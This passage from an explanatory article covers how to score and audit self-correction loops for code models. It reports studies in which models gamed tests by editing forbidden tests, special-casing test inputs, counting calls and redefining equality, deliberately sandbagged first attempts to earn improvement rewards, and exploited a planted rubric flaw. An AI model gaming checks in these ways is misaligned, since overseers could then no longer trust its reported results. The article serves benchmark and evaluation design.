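| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61% | 8% | 62% |

The constraint helped every Llama model but badly hurt every Qwen model, and extraction beat it in all six cases. Westenfelder and colleagues don't explain the difference between the families. The unconstrained runs also used a different prompt, so the constraint may not account for the whole change. A full shell grammar would have constrained more than the first word, but it probably wouldn't have prevented much narration, because almost any English sentence is valid shell syntax.

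Gumaan cites earlier studies in which constraints also made free-form reasoning worse or stopped models from calling tools at all. A common compromise is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final command.

### Running the output and gating the score

A gated score gives credit for similarity only if the output runs:

gated score = similarity × g, where g is 1 if the output runs and 0 otherwise.

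Here similarity is token F1 against the hidden answer `grep -c error app.log`, and the gate removes the credit for copying the request and for narrating. The last column of the table uses a stricter gate, where g is 1 only if the command also prints the right count.

| Output | F1 | Runs? | F1 if it runs | F1 if the count is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated first attempt (A) | 0.29 | yes | 0.29 | 0 |
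| Copied request (B) | 0.40 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Narrated correction (C) | 0.50 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Working `awk` command (D) | 0.22 | yes | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| `grep -vc error app.log` | 0.75 | yes | 0.75 | 0 |

Under the weaker gate, the repeated first attempt still beats the `awk` command because `wc -l app.log` runs, even though it counts the wrong lines. The command with `-vc`, which counts the lines that don't contain errors, scores highest. A loop that selected outputs by this score would reward commands that run and look right instead of rewarding prose.

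A check that a corrected command runs needs a careful definition of "runs". Programs return a number called an exit status when they finish, and 0 normally means success. But `grep` returns 1 when it finds no matching line, so on a log without errors, the correct command would print the correct count, 0, and still fail a check that requires an exit status of 0. An empty command would pass that check because it returns 0.

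The stricter gate ranks the working command first, but its score of 0.22 is low for a correct answer. A working command that shared no tokens with the hidden answer would score 0, the same as a failure. One fix is to give every correct output 1 point and add the similarity only to break ties. If any working command is acceptable, the scorer can drop the similarity.

### Testing the result

A single test file is easy to pass by accident. Suppose each of the 7 matching lines in the original log contains the word "error" once. The table adds two logs, one with 50 lines and no errors, and one with 10 lines, 3 of which match, including one that contains the word twice.

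| Command | 200 lines, 7 match | 50 lines, none match | 10 lines, 3 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| `wc -l app.log` | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| `echo 7` | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| `grep -o error app.log \| wc -l` | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| `awk '/error/{n++} END{print n}' app.log` | 7 | (blank) | 3 |
| `awk '/error/{n++} END{print n+0}' app.log` | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Four of these five commands would pass a test that used only the first log. The command that always prints 7 and the `awk` command without `+0` fail on the log without errors. The command that counts words instead of lines fails on the third log.

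More tests don't help if they all miss the same mistake. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give the example of relu, a function that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A program that always returns 0 would pass any number of tests that use random negative inputs. They found that weak random testing of this general kind led KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU code, to overstate the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

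The tests should also check what the command changed. An earlier benchmark that Westenfelder and colleagues built on checks the printed output and also compares the file system before and after each command. In the log file example, this would catch a command that printed 7 and then deleted the log.

If a failed test leads to another correction prompt, the wording of that prompt still matters. Small models repeated a failed call much less often when Gumaan described the failure instead of quoting the call.

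### Tests written by a model

Correction loops often have no human-written tests, so they use a model to generate them. If those tests are wrong, the loop can turn a correct program into a wrong one. In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate which generated tests are reliable before the loop uses them.

Their method has a model write ten simple, slow programs for the same problem, on the assumption that slow programs are easier to get right. It runs all ten on about 300 random inputs and records which programs gave the most common output for each input. Dawid–Skene, a statistical method developed to combine labels from fallible annotators, then estimates how reliable each program is. It alternates between estimating whether the most common output is right for each input and estimating how often each program errs, until the estimates stop changing. If the best program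 scores at least 0.95, its outputs become the expected results for new tests. Otherwise, the loop uses only the tests that came with the problem.

A simple majority vote would do worse, because programs with different bugs can give the same wrong output. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a coupon that requires at least 3 items and a total of at least 25. Three programs apply the rule correctly, two wrongly require a total above 25, and two wrongly require more than 3 items.

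| Purchase | Correct programs | Wrong about the total | Wrong about the items | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total 25, 5 items | 3 say valid | 2 say invalid | 2 say valid | valid (right) |
| Total 40, 3 items | 3 say valid | 2 say valid | 2 say invalid | valid (right) |
| Total 25, 3 items | 3 say valid | 2 say invalid | 2 say invalid | invalid (wrong) |

Averaged over the three purchases, each correct program agrees with 13/21 of the programs (counting itself) and each wrong one with 11/21, so voting barely separates them. Dawid–Skene uses the whole pattern of agreement and rates the correct programs clearly higher.

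On 182 recent competition problems, TextGrad, an existing self-correction method, gave GPT-5.2 critical feedback on already correct programs in an average of 113.2 cases, compared with 14.0 for the new method. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the number fell from 50.4 to 7.4, but the share of problems solved rose only from 31.5% to 32.5%, about as much as results varied between runs. Most of the misleading feedback had apparently wasted effort without breaking the program. Part of the reduction comes from using fewer tests. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the new method found no sufficiently reliable program for 49% of problems and added no tests for those problems.

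The estimates also depend on the quality of the model's programs. When Dong and colleagues checked the programs the method relied on, 88.5% of GPT-5.2's were correct, but only 50.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's were. In cases with both correct and incorrect candidates, the method relied on an incorrect one between 3.1% and 14.3% of the time, depending on how many different kinds of wrong output there were.

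### Auditing the scorer

Before using a scorer, its designer can test it on outputs that obviously deserve no credit: a copy of the request, the unchanged first attempt, a description of a fix and an empty answer. The scorer is unfit for selection or training if any of these scores higher than a working solution, and a tie is also a warning.

The working solution used to audit a scorer should look different from the reference answer. If the designer of the log file scorer tested it only with `grep -c error app.log`, which has a perfect F1, word overlap would pass the audit easily. Word overlap does worse when the working solution is the `awk` command.

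| Scorer | Bad outputs that beat the `awk` command | Bad outputs that tie with it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against the hidden answer | request, first attempt, narration | none |
| F1 against the request | request, first attempt, narration | none |
| BLEU without smoothing | none | all four |
| Exit status of 0 | none | first attempt, empty answer |
| F1 if the output runs | first attempt | none |
| Right count on all three logs | none | none |

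Scoring an empty answer has exposed a flaw in τ-bench, a well-known benchmark that tests agents on customer-service tasks. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Refusing an impossible request and ignoring it both leave the booking unchanged, so a check of the booking alone can't distinguish them.

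A review of ten popular agent benchmarks found seven in which a passing score did not reliably mean success. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing a single task. WebArena overstated performance by 5.2%, partly because of flaws in its text matching. According to the review's checklist, a scorer that looks for the right answer anywhere in a reply must also handle the word "not" and replies that list every possible answer, such as a narration that mentions `grep`, `awk` and `wc` to be safe.

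An audit also needs outputs that should pass. The designer can run several correct solutions through the scorer and inspect any it rejects. This check would have exposed many of the wrong reference answers that Westenfelder and colleagues found in the older shell benchmark.

If the scorer is a model, the list of bad outputs should include a false report, such as "Fixed. It now counts only the lines with errors", and an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which Zhao and colleagues found could fool judges. Any list made in advance will miss something, such as the ellipsis in Pang and colleagues' translation experiment, which nobody would have thought to test. It therefore makes sense to repeat the audit during training by having a person or an independent test judge the highest-scoring recent outputs.

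### Reporting what the revision changed

In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) counted wrong answers that became right separately from right answers that became wrong, as Zhang later did for 29 open-weight models. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that Gumaan and Verma also used. The changes in the table are percentages of all exercises.

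| Method | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to revise | 43.8% | 44.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Self-Refine (own critique) | 43.8% | 38.2% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| Critique from GPT-4.1 | 43.8% | 41.8% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| CoCoS (trained to revise) | 45.0% | 54.2% | 11.0% | 1.8% |

Self-Refine, in which the model critiques its program and rewrites it, fixed twice as many programs as the plain request but broke 14 times as many. Feedback from the much stronger GPT-4.1 fixed more programs than Self-Refine and broke slightly more. Models are easier to compare by recovery rate, the share of wrong programs corrected, and harm rate, the share of right programs broken. Self-Refine had a recovery rate of about 5% (2.8 out of 56.2) and a harm rate of about 19% (8.4 out of 43.8). CoCoS, the reinforcement learning method the researchers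 propose, had a recovery rate of 20% and a harm rate of 4%.

#### Improving by starting badly

Rewarding or reporting only the improvement can lead a model to start badly, a risk that SCoRe's progress bonus also carried. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass. CoCoS uses the reward

(r₂ − r₁) + γ × r₁, with γ = 0.5.

This equals r₂ − 0.5 × r₁. A wrong program followed by a right one can earn up to 1, while two right programs earn only 0.5. Even so, the first attempts stayed as good as the original model's. When the researchers set γ to 0, so that only the improvement counted, the model often made its first program worse on purpose.

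In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing in a model that writes code to reproduce a chart from an image. They compared training with and without a bonus when the second chart scored higher than the first.

| | First chart, average score | Second chart, average score | Charts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| Bonus for improving | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% |

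With the bonus, the model learned to write extremely poor first versions, so many more charts improved on revision but the final charts were hardly better. A report should therefore always give the first score, the final score, and both the improvements and the declines.

#### Now running or now better

Tang and colleagues also separated two ways a revision can raise a score. Code that crashed may now run, or code that already ran may now produce a better chart.

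| Model | Code that runs, first and second attempt | Change in overall score | Change where both attempts ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8%, 85.5% | +1.5 | −1.03 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.2%, 95.5% | +0.4 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0%, 96.7% | +1.1 | +0.85 |
| MM-ReCoder | 92.5%, 96.5% | +1.3 | +0.30 |

Both Qwen models improved overall only because more of their code ran. When the first chart had already worked, revising it made it slightly worse on average. A gated score is especially likely to hide this decline, because an output that starts to run jumps from 0 to its similarity score.

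Some repairs are even more superficial. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, the first program correctly found duplicates in a list, but the tests couldn't call it because its function had the wrong name. The second attempt changed little more than the name. That correction is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model can find an error in its reasoning.

#### Comparing with fresh answers

A correction loop also gets more chances than a single attempt, so it should beat fresh samples that use as many tokens or as much computing time. Small models in Verma's and İşcan's experiments did no better overall with feedback than by trying again from scratch.

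The fresh samples should use the same information as the loop. If the loop stops as soon as a test passes, the sampling should too. CoCoS had no test results when it revised, so its fresh sample would just be another answer, on average about as accurate as the first. Sampling a second time therefore can't explain its gain of 9.2 points. But the same compute could also be used to generate several answers and choose the one whose outputs agree with most of the others, and Cho and colleagues did not report such a comparison at equal compute.

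### When models game the tests

The command `echo 7` passes the first log file test without reading the log. Worse, an agent with permission to edit files could delete the 193 lines that contain no errors, so that even `wc -l app.log`, which counts every line, prints 7. Coding agents have used both kinds of trick.

*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark, measures cheating with tests that contradict the task description. One version changes the expected result of a single test, and another adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The model has instructions to follow the written description, leave the tests unmodified, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Any program that passes has therefore violated the description, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats.

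With one changed test, GPT-5 passed 76% of impossible tasks based on real software projects but only 2.9% of those based on short programming problems. The first group gave the agent more tools and many files to work with. The models used four methods:

- They edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it.
- They wrote code that recognized a test's input and returned the expected answer.
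- They counted how often a test had called the function, and gave different answers to the same question.
- They redefined what "equal" meant, so that any comparison succeeded.

To cheat, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods. On short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict prompt. On the software projects, the strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

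Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests restored their performance on those tasks, but they still wrote code to recognize particular tests. For the log file, the equivalent precaution is to run the command on fresh copies of logs the model has never seen.

Cheating is harder to detect afterwards in realistic projects. Judging models caught 86% to 89% of cheating attempts on the short problems and 42% to 65% on the software projects. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found a judging model highly effective in clear cases, on short programming problems where agents could easily edit or memorize the tests. Hidden tests added little to detection on those problems.

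That finding doesn't conflict with the benefit of hiding tests in *ImpossibleBench*, where the aim was to prevent cheating. A hidden test can show that a program is wrong, but failing one is weak evidence of cheating because honest mistakes also cause failures. The reason for a failure hardly matters for scoring, so hidden tests remain useful for deciding which corrections get credit.

### When there is nothing to run

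Many corrections are to essays, legal arguments or explanations, which can't be tested by running them. Usually, a model judges them against a checklist of yes-or-no questions instead. *RefineBench* has 1,000 problems with an average of 9.9 such questions each, and about a third of the problems come from law, the humanities and social science.

Lee and colleagues wrote most of the questions with the help of language models, starting from a reference answer to each problem. They had GPT-4.1 apply every question to its reference answer and discarded the 1.1% of questions that the answer failed. Six experts with doctorates then reviewed 854 questions and approved 96.1%. These checks show that good answers pass, but a full scorer audit would also test whether an empty answer or a confident description of a better essay fails.

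In the experiment where most large models exceeded 90%, the correction prompt listed the checklist questions that the last draft had failed, and the judge then used those questions again to score the new draft. The model could see part of its scoring rule, so a high score shows that it can satisfy stated requirements, which is narrower than general skill at revision. Lee and colleagues also tested a version that reveals only some of the failed questions, so the rest serve as hidden tests of whether the model can find the remaining problems itself.

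A good checklist should make it easy to reject a correction that is only described. For the log file, the first question could be whether the reply contains exactly one command that would run as written. For an essay, it could be whether the reply contains the revised essay, not just a description of the changes. The answer should decide the whole score, because otherwise a well-written description could earn points for everything it mentions.

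#### Letting the model repair the rubric

A checklist can also be wrong, and *Specification Self-Correction* has the model repair it. The model first answers under a flawed rubric and explains how its answer meets the rubric. It then rewrites the rubric and answers again under the new version. The idea is that a model can see a flaw more easily when it has just exploited it.

In the main experiment, five models each wrote 48 creative texts. Their rubrics contained what looked like leaked grading code that would give the maximum score to any text with a certain irrelevant word, such as "exorbitant" in a film review. The figures show how often the word appeared.

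| Model | Flawed rubric | Told not to exploit it | After rewriting the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 67% | 62% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 71% | 46% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 19% | 8% |
| Mistral Small | 57% | 50% | 0% |

The average fell from 59% to 3.2%, whereas just telling the models not to exploit the rubric left it at about 42%. A separate judge, using the original rubric without the trap, rated the final texts at least as good as the first ones. In a smaller test, two coding agents with eight tasks each were given instructions containing a false claim that a secret benchmark rewarded an irrelevant habit, such as ending every text with a question. The agents complied in 69% of cases at first and in none after rewriting their instructions.

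The flaws were planted and conspicuous, which probably made them easy to remove. The prompt also told the models to maximize their score under the rubric, so a model that used the special word was arguably doing as asked. The study did not test rewriting the rubric without first exploiting it. A model asked for a clean copy might drop a stray piece of code even without understanding the trick.

A rubric for the log file would have a subtler flaw if it gave points for naming the right program, option and file. It would look normal, but the narration would earn full marks. To repair it, the model would have to detect that the rubric doesn't require a command. The method also can't fix a scorer that the model isn't shown, such as an F1 formula with a hidden answer. If the rewritten rubric then set the model's own reward, the model could increase that reward by making the rubric easier. Decoupling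 removes this incentive from self-grades.
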